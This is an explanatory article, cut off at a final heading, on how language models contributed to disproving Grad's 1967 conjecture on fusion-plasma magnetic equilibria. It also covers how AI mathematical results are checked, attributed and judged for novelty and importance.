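# AI-assisted discovery in mathematics and fusion energy: what would count as genuine AI insight, and how to verify it

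## What is an AI discovery, and why compare mathematics with fusion?

An AI discovery, in the broad sense used by newspapers, companies and researchers, is a mathematical or scientific result for which an AI system supplied something its users did not already have. This may be a statement nobody had thought to make, an object with a property people were looking for, or a proof of a claim. Mathematics has produced a series of famous cases. Those from 2026 listed in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) include the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Fusion research, which aims to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, also uses AI. In September 2026, AI contributed to a result in both fields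 when researchers working with language models disproved Grad's conjecture, a 1967 proposal about the magnetic fields that hold a fusion plasma.

Fusion theory is largely mathematics, and mathematicians can settle claims about its equations at a desk, but nobody can settle a claim about a fusion reactor that way because a reactor is a machine. The comparison between the two fields depends on this difference.

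### Finding and checking

A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians propose or believe but have not yet proved or disproved. A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the statement, with each step following by logic from agreed assumptions or earlier steps. It covers every case at once, even when there are infinitely many. A single case in which a general statement fails, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47 for n = 0, 1 and 2. These are all prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves), and the formula keeps giving primes up to n = 39. Someone might well conjecture that it always does. But at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false even though it held for the first forty cases.

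Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 that allowed five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. Dividing by each prime in turn succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Pomerance spent some minutes looking for a shortcut, started dividing too late, and ran out of time. The shortcut is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares can always be factored, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97. Anyone who has these two numbers can check them with one multiplication, without knowing whether they came from insight, routine calculation or a lucky guess.

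Factoring a number becomes much harder relative to checking the factors as the number grows. An estimate published in *Scientific American* in the 1970s said that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Researchers factored it in 1994 using a method developed by Pomerance, and they could still check the result by multiplying the factors.

Some AI results in mathematics are easy to check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit set of polynomials in three variables, and Liu reports that a computer verification followed within a day. A long proof is harder to check because someone has to follow every step, and one false intermediate result invalidates whatever depends on it. This difficulty is older than language models. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer work through more cases than a person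 could survey, and mathematicians argued for years over whether that was a proof. Proof assistants, programs that verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, now do much of the checking.

### The kinds of system

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, roughly a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work at length before it answers, trying approaches and correcting mistakes along the way. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that runs tools such as a literature search, keeps notes, and selects what the model reads next. In an agent team, many agents work on different parts of one job and share what they have established. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI put thousands of agents on a single question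 about the equations of fluid flow.

In automated search with a scoring program, the model proposes many candidates, an ordinary program scores each one, and the best go into the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with short computer programs, which a language model writes and rewrites. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a trial in which four mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 and equalled it in 36. Because the method depends on checks that take little time and computing, it suits problems whose goal is a number that a program can compute, but not questions about why something is true, which have no such score.

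Results called AI discoveries differ widely in how much people contributed to them. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu asked ChatGPT about an optimisation problem that had been open for 42 years, and it produced a series of wrong proofs. Ryu kept the correct parts, included them in the next prompt, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 to describe such differences, and notes that the scale does not measure how reliable a system is or how important its discoveries are.

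### Five questions in one headline

Public claims rarely distinguish these things. In late October, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that humans had stalled for 59 years before AI found a way in a few hours, and credited Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) and *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) had already disproved Grad's conjecture in September, both with models from other companies. The headline gives no sign of this earlier work or of what the result means for a reactor, if anything.

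A claim that an AI has made a discovery raises five questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whose idea it was, whether it matters, and whether it explains anything.

Correctness comes first because the other questions hardly arise without it, and it is less certain than announcements suggest. Liu notes that of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, three were withdrawn within days over a sign error and fourteen needed revision. A correct result may still not be new. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that when Aletheia went through 700 problems listed as open, it helped to identify 9 whose solutions were already in print, some in obscure papers.

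Even the people involved in a discovery can find it hard to say whose idea it was. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues used a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a problem in geometry. The proof was so clear that they could see how to prove the general case. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked Quanta Magazine, and he had no firm answer.

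Specialists should judge whether a result matters, and fame is a poor guide. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but Liu says experts care mostly about its two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a call to protect the field's values that the International Mathematical Union endorses, raises a related worry. The Next Web reports the worry as being that researchers may come to favour questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts find them deep.

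Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. By that standard, a correct proof that explains little would be only a partial success. Liu likewise treats verification and understanding as separate stages of research. Understanding a proof means grasping why it works, which of its ideas is essential, and how it connects to other results.

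An invented example shows how much the answers can differ for a single result. A start-up announces that its model has refuted the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, by finding that it fails at n = 44. The result is correct, since the formula gives 2021 = 43 × 47. It is not new, because textbooks have long given the failure at n = 40. The idea came from the user, who suspected the pattern might fail and told the model to try values above 39. The result is unimportant because no other theorem depends on the claim. It also doesn't explain why the formula fails at 44, beyond showing that 2021 has factors.

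Both counterexamples refute the claim equally well, but only the old one, n = 40, gives a reason for the failure. There the formula becomes 40 × 40 + 40 + 41, which regroups as 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41. Seeing the role of 41 makes it clear that the formula must also fail at every positive multiple of 41, because 41 then divides all three terms.

### Holding a plasma with magnets

Fusion reactors will most likely run on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen whose nuclei join to make helium and a fast neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so they have to collide at great speed, which in practice requires temperatures up to ten times that of the sun's centre (Imbert-Gérard, Paul and Wright, *An Introduction to Stellarators*, 2019). At these temperatures matter is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei, and it must stay well away from any solid wall. Magnetic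 fields can confine it because charged particles circle tightly around the field lines.

The particles still stream freely along the lines, so designers close the lines into a ring. A plain ring does not work, and Hammond (2026) explains why in *Stellarators*, a lecture at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The field curves and weakens towards the outside of the ring, which makes electrons and nuclei drift in opposite vertical directions. The separated charges create a vertical electric field, which pushes the whole plasma outwards. Designers therefore twist the lines into a helix around the ring. Particles then pass quickly from top to bottom and back, so the drift carries them outwards on one part of the trip and inwards on another. Hammond compares this to turning a honey dipper to keep the honey from dripping off.

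Physicists measure the twist by the rotational transform, the number of turns a field line makes the short way round the ring for each turn the long way. In a good field, every line stays on one doughnut-shaped surface, called a flux surface, and these surfaces are nested. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Magnetic confinement* compares them to the layers of an onion, each with its own constant temperature and density.

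There are two main ways to get the twist. A tokamak gets it by driving a large electric current through the plasma. Apart from small imperfections, the machine is axisymmetric, meaning that rotating it about its central axis changes nothing, and this symmetry guarantees nested surfaces. But sudden disruptions can damage a tokamak's inner walls. A stellarator, which the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer conceived in 1951, gets its twist mainly from magnets outside the plasma. It needs little or no plasma current and can run steadily, but it is not axisymmetric, and its cross-section changes shape on the way round.

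That loss makes the mathematics hard. In magnetohydrodynamics (MHD), which treats the plasma as a conducting fluid, a steady state has to satisfy two equations:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p and ∇ · **B** = 0,

where **B** is the magnetic field and p the pressure. The left side of the first equation is the magnetic force, which has to balance the push of the pressure; the second is a law that all magnetic fields obey. The magnetic force acts at right angles to the field. Along a field line, then, nothing can hold back a pressure difference, and the pressure must be the same everywhere on the line.

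In a perfectly symmetric tokamak, the problem reduces to a single equation on a two-dimensional cross-section. This reduction isn't possible for a stellarator. Some of its field lines may wander through a whole region instead of staying on a surface, and the pressure in that region becomes uniform. Lecture slides from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory show that separate "islands" and regions of chaotic field lines can replace the nested surfaces.

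Intact surfaces also pose a problem. Where the rotational transform is a fraction, each field line closes on itself after a whole number of trips around the ring (two for a transform of 1/2), and a certain total along the line must be equal for all the lines on that surface. Axisymmetry makes the totals equal automatically. Without it, the condition must hold separately on infinitely many surfaces packed arbitrarily close together. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain that this appears to force the pressure to flatten. They call the existence of three-dimensional equilibria with nested pressure surfaces the central mathematical question of stellarator theory.

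### Testing a theorem and testing a reactor

Liu observes that research mathematics is free of "physical-world noise" and that correctness in it is objective in principle. Pomerance compares factoring to the experimental sciences, except that results are tested against the whole numbers instead of nature. That test is immediate and free. A fusion result has to be tested on a real plasma in a real machine, and several things can go wrong before the outcome is known.

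The equations are approximations. Imbert-Gérard and colleagues write that following every particle in a plasma, each acting on all the others, would be hopeless, so physicists choose from a hierarchy of simpler models, including MHD. A theorem about an MHD equilibrium therefore describes an ideal fluid, and a real plasma can behave in ways that fluid cannot. Early stellarators had the flux surfaces and rotational transform that the theory required, but they still confined their plasma poorly. According to Hammond, this is partly because some particles bounce back and forth between places where the field is strong, and these particles can drift across the surfaces and escape.

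Someone then has to build the reactor. Hammond's laboratory had partly built a stellarator called NCSX when cost and schedule overruns ended the project. The US Department of Energy's *The Road to a Future Powered by Fusion May Be Twisty* (2026) describes how the start-up Thea Energy tried an alternative arrangement of magnets that proved impractical and too expensive, then went back to analyse what had gone wrong. Neither problem came from a faulty theorem. Cost doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it can make a reactor useless to a power company. A reactor must also produce more fusion power than its operators use to heat the plasma, which only measurement can establish.

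"Correct" can therefore mean more things in fusion than in mathematics. It may mean that a field solves the equations, that the equations describe the plasma well enough, or that a working machine can produce the field at an affordable cost. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. Landreman, a plasma physicist, is careful about this distinction. The paper calls it reassuring that strongly asymmetric equilibria with perfect flux surfaces "do in principle exist", and the practical use it suggests for them is testing the computer codes that calculate equilibria.

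## How did AI help to disprove Grad's conjecture about fusion plasmas?

Two papers from September 2026 disproved Grad's conjecture, and language models played a different role in each. For the first, three mathematicians planned a long proof and used models to fill in the technical details. For the second, a plasma physicist used a model to find explicit formulas short enough to check by hand. In October and November, other groups, also using models, extended the result to fields with less symmetry, to rings with more repeating segments, and to knotted rings.

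### What Grad conjectured

The conjecture concerns solutions of the equilibrium equations, (∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p and ∇ · **B** = 0, in a ring-shaped region. In 1967 Harold Grad, a mathematician at New York University, wrote that it was "very unlikely" that a general class of such equilibria existed with a smooth pressure (one without jumps or kinks) unless they had an additional symmetry. In 1985 he wrote more definitely that, apart from some symmetric exceptions, there were "no families of solutions depending smoothly on a parameter". Families matter in practice because if someone changes the shape of a machine slightly, there should be a slightly different equilibrium to match, and a single isolated solution would not guarantee that.

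Grad's doubt came from the surfaces where the rotational transform is a fraction and every field line closes on itself. On such a surface, a pressure gradient would drive an infinite current unless ∮ dℓ/|**B**| is the same for every line, where dℓ is a short piece of the line's length and |**B**| is the strength of the field. This total is the time a particle would take to travel once along the line if its speed always equalled the field strength. Where the totals differ, the pressure has to be flat, which seemed to leave no room for it to vary anywhere. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues recount that in 2017 the physicists Hudson and Kraus similarly argued that the pressure must level off around every fractional surface, which gives it a fractal profile.

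Later authors mostly use a version of the conjecture that Peter Constantin, Theodore Drivas and Daniel Ginsberg published in 2021. De Lacy and Sato (2026) give it in full in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*. It applies to a smooth equilibrium in a ring or cylinder, with nested pressure surfaces that fill the region. The field may vanish only on the magnetic axis, the closed curve at the centre of the nested surfaces. There must also be nearby equilibria that are not just shifted or rescaled copies of the original. Under the conjecture, an equilibrium that meets these conditions has at least one of three symmetries: mirror symmetry in some plane, axisymmetry, or symmetry under a screw motion.

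To refute the conjecture, someone has to produce an equilibrium that meets all the conditions and has none of the three symmetries, though it may have others. Most stellarators, for example, consist of several identical segments, so rotating them by one segment leaves them unchanged. This symmetry is not one of the conjecture's exceptions.

### Partial results before 2026

Mathematicians had found many equilibria without axisymmetry, but none was a counterexample to the conjecture. In 1970 Dietrich Lortz proved that non-axisymmetric, ring-shaped equilibria with varying pressure exist. However, they have a mirror plane, which the conjecture allows. Their rotational transform is also zero, which means that their field lines have no twist and cannot confine a plasma. Lortz had no formula for these fields, only a proof that a certain procedure, repeated indefinitely, converges to a solution.

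In the 1990s Salat and Kaiser found exact solutions with none of the three symmetries, but in an infinitely long tube with a straight axis. Oscar Bruno and Peter Laurence obtained ring-shaped solutions in 1996 by letting the pressure jump from one layer to the next, with a thin sheet of current at each jump, so their solutions are not smooth. Others expanded the field as a series in the distance from the magnetic axis or in a small departure from axisymmetry. Harold Weitzner carried such expansions to all orders but did not prove that the series converge.

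The closest result short of a disproof came in October 2025, when Drivas, Tarek Elgindi and Ginsberg constructed smooth steady flows of an ideal fluid in a periodic cylinder, a tube in which whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. Steady flow obeys the same equations as a magnetic equilibrium, with the fluid's velocity in place of the magnetic field **B**, so these flows also give magnetic equilibria. They have no continuous symmetry, but they have a mirror plane, and all their streamlines are closed. Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg asked whether such flows exist without the mirror symmetry. They also proposed a stricter version of the conjecture, limited to equilibria in which, on almost every surface, a single field line eventually covers the whole surface.

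### The first disproof

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues started from one of Salat and Kaiser's straight tubes. Its cross-section is an ellipse that tilts back and forth along the tube, and each field line is a loop around the tube. They took one period of this pattern, bent it slightly, and joined N copies into a ring. Bending upsets the balance between the magnetic force and the pressure, but the imbalance is smaller when the ring has more segments, because each one curves less. They then corrected the shape repeatedly until the balance was exact.

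Each correction requires solving a simplified, linear version of the equations. The solution is always somewhat less smooth than the input, so after enough rounds no smoothness would be left. A technique named after John Nash and Jürgen Moser compensates by smoothing the result at each step, but it works only if the linear solutions satisfy strict bounds. Proving these bounds takes up about a hundred pages of the paper.

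The theorem holds for every sufficiently large N, but it gives no explicit threshold. Along each segment, the tilt of the ellipse varies around a fixed value as cos ζ + λ sin 2ζ, where ζ is the position in the segment. This asymmetric pattern rules out every mirror symmetry. The only motions that leave the equilibrium unchanged are rotations by whole segments, and varying λ gives a continuous family of different equilibria. This refutes the 2021 version of the conjecture.

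The field is a poor model for a fusion device because it vanishes along the magnetic axis, and all the other field lines circle the axis the short way without travelling around the ring. The field also has no closed-form formula.

### A field made by stretching

Landreman's paper followed within days, with a field that anyone can write down. It starts from an axisymmetric equilibrium of a type known since the 1960s. With R for the distance from the vertical axis and Z for the height, its components are

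B_R = 2Z/R, B_φ = I/R, B_Z = 1 − R², where I = √(1 − (R² − 1)² − 4Z²).

They point away from the vertical axis, around it, and upwards. Now imagine a particle that moves along a field line with a velocity equal to the field at each point. Its acceleration is (**B**₀ · ∇)**B**₀, where **B**₀ is this starting field, and for this particular field the acceleration is remarkably simple. In the radial direction there are three contributions, −4Z²/R³, 2(1 − R²)/R and −I²/R³, which add up to −R. In the vertical direction the result is −4Z. In ordinary coordinates **x** = (x, y, z), this means

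(**B**₀ · ∇)**B**₀ = −D**x**, with D = diag(1, 1, 4),

where diag(1, 1, 4) is the matrix that multiplies x and y by 1 and z by 4.

The particle therefore moves as if three independent springs were pulling it back towards the centre, with the vertical spring four times as stiff as the other two. A spring four times as stiff oscillates twice as fast, so the particle goes up and down twice while it travels once around the ring.

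The next step is to stretch the whole field in one horizontal direction and squeeze it in the other. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1, set a = √(1 + ε) and b = √(1 − ε), and let A = diag(a, b, 1). The new field is

**B**(**x**) = A**B**₀(A⁻¹**x**).

The new field at any point is the old field's arrow from the corresponding point before the stretch, stretched in the same way. This field is no longer axisymmetric, and we still have to check that it satisfies the two equations.

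The condition ∇ · **B** = 0 means that the rates at which each component changes along its own direction add up to zero. Stretching multiplies both the x-component and distances along x by a, so the rate of change stays the same. The same is true for y, so the sum is still zero.

For force balance, a standard identity splits the magnetic force into two parts:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = (**B** · ∇)**B** − ∇(|**B**|²/2).

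The second part is already a gradient. If the first part is one as well, a pressure exists that balances the total. By the chain rule, the first part for the stretched field is

(**B** · ∇)**B** = −ADA⁻¹**x** = −D**x**.

The last step holds because A and D are both diagonal, so they can be applied in either order, and A cancels A⁻¹. Since −D**x** is minus the gradient of Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2, the pressure is C − Q − |**B**|²/2 for some constant C.

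The springs illustrate the cancellation. A weight that can swing through 10 centimetres on a spring can also swing through 12, and stretching the path in x or y changes only the size of the swing. Stretching it along a slanted direction would fail because it would mix the horizontal and vertical motions, whose springs differ in stiffness.

Some arithmetic confirms the formulas at individual points. Written out in full, the stretched field is

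**B** = ((2zx − (a/b)Fy)/s, (2zy + (b/a)Fx)/s, 1 − s),

with s = x²/a² + y²/b² and F = √(1 − (1 − s)² − 4z²). Landreman labels the pressure surfaces by ψ = (x² + y² + 4z² + |**B**|² − 2 + ε²)/4, which is zero on the magnetic axis and grows outwards, while the pressure falls.

Take ε = 1/2 and the point (0.866, 0, 0), where x² = 3/4. Then a² = 3/2, so s = 1/2 and F = 0.866. The field is (0, 0.866, 0.5) and its squared strength is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. The label is (3/4 + 1 − 2 + 1/4)/4 = 0, so this point lies on the magnetic axis. An eighth of a turn further, at (0.612, 0.612, 0.25), the field is (−0.612, 0.612, 0) and the label is again 0. Both points are 0.866 from the vertical line through the centre, but the second is higher by 0.25. The magnetic axis goes up and down on its way round, which cannot happen in an axisymmetric field.

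The new pressure surfaces group the field lines differently from the old ones, so they are not simply stretched copies. Landreman gives every field line two labels, u and v, which it keeps through the stretch. In the axisymmetric field, the labels of the lines on one pressure surface form a circle around u = v = 0. In the stretched field, they form a circle around u = −ε/2, v = 0, so a different line has become the axis. This regrouping is possible because every line closes. If a single line covered its whole surface, lines could not move between that surface and its neighbours.

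The springs also show how the field avoids Grad's obstacle. A spring takes the same time for a large swing as for a small one, so the particle takes exactly 2π to go once around any of the lines. That time is ∮ dℓ/|**B**|, so the integral is the same on every line, as the equilibrium requires, even though the ring's shape is not axisymmetric.

Two symmetries remain. The field is unchanged by half a turn about the vertical axis, while half a turn about the x-axis leaves the shape unchanged but reverses the field, which physicists call stellarator symmetry. Neither symmetry is among the three exceptions. As ε shrinks to zero, the field changes smoothly into the axisymmetric one, so these equilibria form the kind of family that Grad ruled out in 1985.

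### A transform that varies

In the stretched field, the rotational transform is 2 on every surface. Stellarators often have a transform that varies across the plasma, so surfaces where field lines close are interspersed with surfaces where they never do. Landreman's second family covers this case, which had made smooth pressure look impossible.

The construction assumes that the horizontal field simply rotates with height, and it treats the two horizontal components as one complex number:

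B_x + iB_y = e^(−iλz) W(x, y).

As Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, explain, this reduces the three-dimensional problem to an equation in x and y for the function W, which has an exact solution. The surface label is then

ψ = ½[sin²(λz) + λ²B_z²].

Because this is a sum of two squares, every pressure surface is a circle in a plot of λB_z against sin(λz). The magnetic axis is a flat ellipse.

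For one choice of parameters, the transform goes from about 2.2869 on the axis to 2.2878 at the edge. This narrow range contains infinitely many fractions. Where the transform is 183/80 (2.2875), for example, each field line closes after 80 trips round the ring and 183 turns the short way. Grad's condition has to hold separately on each surface where the transform is a fraction.

Issan and colleagues show why it does. How fast the imagined particle turns the short way depends only on the surface and the particle's current angle, not on its position along the ring. All particles on a surface therefore take the same time to complete one full turn, and the same time to complete 183 turns. The time for a full turn follows the same formula as the period of a swinging pendulum. One property of the field thus satisfies infinitely many conditions.

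### The extensions of October and November

Landreman ended the September paper with a list of open questions, including whether explicit solutions exist without stellarator symmetry. Issan and colleagues found some in October by changing both constructions slightly. For the first, they added a term to the axisymmetric field before stretching it. The vertical spring then pulls towards a point above or below the centre, the motion is otherwise the same, and the stretching argument still works. For the second, they used a complex number for a constant that Landreman had taken to be real. These fields still repeat after half a turn about the vertical axis.

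All previous explicit solutions had at most two identical segments, whereas the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X has five and Japan's Large Helical Device has ten. In November, Issan, José and colleagues (2026), in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, gave formulas for solutions with any number N of segments. They add a vertical ripple that repeats N times around the ring and work out which horizontal ripples are needed to balance the forces. Three horizontal ripples suffice, and the equations reduce to ones they can solve exactly. The magnitude of the transform is either zero or N. One case gives explicit formulas for equilibria of a kind that Lortz proved to exist in 1970 without giving explicit formulas.

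De Lacy and Sato removed the last symmetries in the same month. They build the field outwards from a circular axis as a power series and deform it with a pattern that varies around the circle as cos 3θ + sin 5θ. The first term repeats every third of a turn and the second every fifth. Since 3 and 5 have no common factor, no rotation short of a full turn leaves both terms unchanged. Because one term is a cosine and the other a sine, no reflection that reverses the direction around the circle leaves both unchanged either. A further term, proportional to the square of the deformation's size, rules out the only remaining possibility, a reflection in the plane of the circle. They prove that the series converges close enough to the axis. The result contradicts even the weaker conjecture that a smooth equilibrium must have some symmetry.

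Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), who had long worked on this problem, then showed in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* that the ring can form any knot. They treat an axisymmetric equilibrium as if it went round several times, like a rope coiled on top of itself, and move the coincident layers apart until the central line becomes a braid. A theorem from 1923 guarantees that every knot can be made by joining the ends of some braid. These fields have no symmetry either, and their transform can have any fixed value other than zero. If that value is irrational, each field line comes arbitrarily close to every point of its surface, so the stricter conjecture of 2025 fails as well. The group had already found knotted counterexamples in 2025, but with a field so rough that it need not have derivatives.

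### What the models did and what the authors did

All six papers include a statement on the use of AI. The table gives the main points.

| Work (2026) | Models | What the models did | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, September | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5; later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Filled in technical details, helped with calculations, wrote the code for the computer check | Set up the problem, planned the proof, guided the coding, checked all statements and proofs |
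| Landreman, September | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Found the solutions, drafted parts of the paper | Confirmed all equations by hand |
| Issan and colleagues, October | Gemini 4 | Proposed the generalised solutions, drafted parts of the paper, wrote checking code | Chose the problem, steered the agents, re-derived every result and checked it symbolically |
| Issan and colleagues, November | Gemini 4 | Worked on the analysis under guidance, helped with the paper and the checking scripts | Posed the problem, reviewed all derivations and symbolic checks |
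| de Lacy and Sato, November | GPT-6 Astra Ultra | Helped to discover the solution | Checked all results by hand |
| Enciso and colleagues, November | ChatGPT | Helped with exploration, calculations, literature searches and drafting | Take full responsibility for the results and arguments |

The first paper shows the division of labour most clearly. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues began in July 2026 and wrote a detailed roadmap before they turned to the models. The models also pointed out where the plan needed more detail. The researchers used the two newest models in the late stages of the computer check and for proofreading, and they state that neither contributed to the mathematics. So people devised the strategy, while AI did much of the detailed work in a proof of more than 140 pages.

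Landreman attributes more to the model, writing in the acknowledgements that the solutions "were discovered using" GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model, and that the author confirmed every equation manually. The acknowledgements don't describe the prompts, the failed attempts, or how much Landreman had suggested beforehand. It is also unclear whether the idea of stretching a known field came from the model, or whether the model produced the formulas first and someone noticed the stretch later. This doesn't affect the correctness of the result, but it matters a good deal in deciding whose idea it was.

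How each group could check its result depended on the form the result took. A reader with some calculus can confirm Landreman's first family in an afternoon by differentiating the formulas and substituting them into the two equations. The two groups that used Gemini had software do the same algebra symbolically and also worked through the derivations themselves. The proof by Gómez-Serrano and colleagues has no such short check, so they used Lean, a proof assistant, to check the main theorem. They put the definitions and the theorem's statement in a separate file so that readers can see exactly what Lean has verified.

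De Lacy and Sato's field is the sum of an infinite series, so they added up the terms to degree 18 and measured how far the forces were out of balance. The largest error they found was about a millionth of one per cent close to the axis, but 3.6 per cent on the outermost surface they tried. These figures illustrate the construction, and the proof doesn't depend on them.

Enciso and colleagues, who had been working on rival constructions, call the September proof "a technical tour de force" and introduce Landreman's formulas with the word "remarkably". Their own paper and de Lacy and Sato's construct counterexamples by different methods, so the conclusion that the conjecture is false no longer depends on a single argument.

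Udinmwen's press story, which credited Gemini with ending 59 years of stalemate in a few hours, does not fit this record. Gemini's first contribution to the subject was the paper of 7 October. Its four authors, three of whom work at Google DeepMind, make no such claim. They write that others had recently found the counterexamples, and they cite both September papers. The "few hours" most likely comes from their remark that promising candidates "appeared within hours". But the agents had been given Landreman's solutions and a list of the questions these left open, and in those hours they found a way to generalise a known counterexample.

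The 59-year figure is also misleading. It is the time between Grad's first statement of the conjecture and its refutation, but Lortz's equilibria appeared only three years after that statement. The first disproof bends a solution from 1995 into a ring.

### What fusion research gains

The first gain is the knowledge that such equilibria exist. Programs that compute stellarator equilibria have relied on this for decades without proof. Two widely used programs, VMEC and DESC, assume nested surfaces and adjust their shape to minimize the energy or the leftover force. Any remaining imbalance could mean that the calculation was too coarse or that no exact equilibrium existed. We now know for certain that an exact equilibrium exists for at least some shapes without axisymmetry.

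The second gain is a set of exact answers for testing these programs. Until 2026, the exact solutions for rings with finite twist and smoothly varying pressure were axisymmetric, so they could not reveal errors that arise only in three dimensions. One possible test uses Landreman's first family with ε = 1/2, an outer surface at ψ = 1/64 and no pressure at the edge. Given this boundary and pressure profile, a program should find a transform of 2 on every surface and an enclosed volume of about 0.267. The average ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure should be exactly 2/57, or about 3.5 per cent. Landreman published scripts with the paper that confirm that numerical equilibria match the formulas.

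The later solutions test other parts of the programs. Most calculations assume stellarator symmetry because it halves the number of coefficients to compute. The October solutions provide exact tests for the case without this symmetry. For one family of these solutions, Issan and colleagues also calculated the magnetic field just outside the plasma, which allows tests of programs that calculate the plasma's edge instead of taking it as an input.

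None of the papers offers a reactor design, partly because of their methods. An engineer chooses the shape of the plasma or the coils and then works out the resulting equilibrium, whereas these constructions produce the shape as part of the solution. De Lacy and Sato warn that the equations may have no solution if the boundary is also fixed in advance. The results therefore show that some non-axisymmetric shapes have perfect surfaces, but not whether a shape an engineer would choose has them.

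An equilibrium can be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Issan and colleagues prove that the equilibria in all three of their November families are unstable to a disturbance in which neighbouring tubes of plasma swap places. Because ∮ dℓ/|**B**| is 2π on every line in the plasma, the swap takes no energy. A slight additional movement along the surfaces then releases energy, so the plasma would start to rearrange itself. Having the same value on every line overcomes Grad's objection, but it also leaves these fields unprotected against this disturbance. Landreman's stretched field has the same property, although Issan and colleagues prove instability only for their own solutions.

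Landreman left open some questions about fields closer to those in real devices. One was about vacuum fields, which exist where there is no plasma and no current. A stellarator's coils produce such a field, and designers often start from it. An answer came within weeks. *Exact Nonsymmetric Vacuum Magnetic Fields with Nested Toroidal Surfaces* (Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for constructing exact vacuum fields with nested surfaces and no continuous symmetry. *Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces* (López, 2026) gives an explicit example with a transform of −1. These fields contain no plasma pressure, so they are not counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, but they cover a case that the counterexamples had left open.

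Landreman also asked about force-free fields, in which current runs exactly along the field lines and so exerts no force. In 2015, Enciso and Peralta-Salas constructed knotted fields of this kind with surfaces that occupy part of the volume. None of the 2026 papers discussed here gives an example with current in which the surfaces fill a whole ring.

The other open question, and the one that matters most for confinement, is whether a non-axisymmetric equilibrium can be exactly quasisymmetric. A field is quasisymmetric if the strength a particle experiences as it moves along a field line varies as it would in a symmetric device, even though the field's shape is not symmetric. This keeps bouncing particles, which escaped from early stellarators, close to their magnetic surfaces. Designers can already achieve quasisymmetry to a good approximation. Expansions around the magnetic axis give some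 reason to doubt that it can be exact, because from the third order on they impose more conditions than there are quantities left to adjust.

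## How do AI systems reach new results in mathematics?

The researchers who disproved Grad's conjecture recorded which models they used but wrote little about how a model got from a question to an answer. Fuller records of other mathematical results show four ways of working: evolving short programs to raise a score, searching for a proof that Lean accepts, having one model write a whole argument, and running a team of agents.

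### Evolving programs against a score

AlphaEvolve is suited to questions such as how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The scoring program would count such pairs. With four points, a square with sides of length 1 scores 4. Squashing it into a diamond whose short diagonal also has length 1 raises the score to 5, the maximum for four points.

AlphaEvolve evolves short programs that each generate an arrangement of points, rather than moving the points directly. In every round, it copies some high-scoring programs into a prompt for a language model to rewrite. Most rewrites are worse, but a bad one wastes only the time it takes to score it. Unlike a list of coordinates, a program can also capture a pattern, such as a grid, that carries over from ten points to a thousand.

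When Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it fell short of the best known answer on only 8. But a high score applies to one case, and mathematicians usually want a statement about all cases. The famous form of the question about points is how fast the maximum grows as n increases without limit, and no finite number of scores can settle that.

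Scores can still help mathematicians decide what to prove. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that experiments with AlphaEvolve helped them formulate two variants of an old conjecture about reconstructing a network from its parts. Their own system then proved one of them.

### Searching for a proof that Lean accepts

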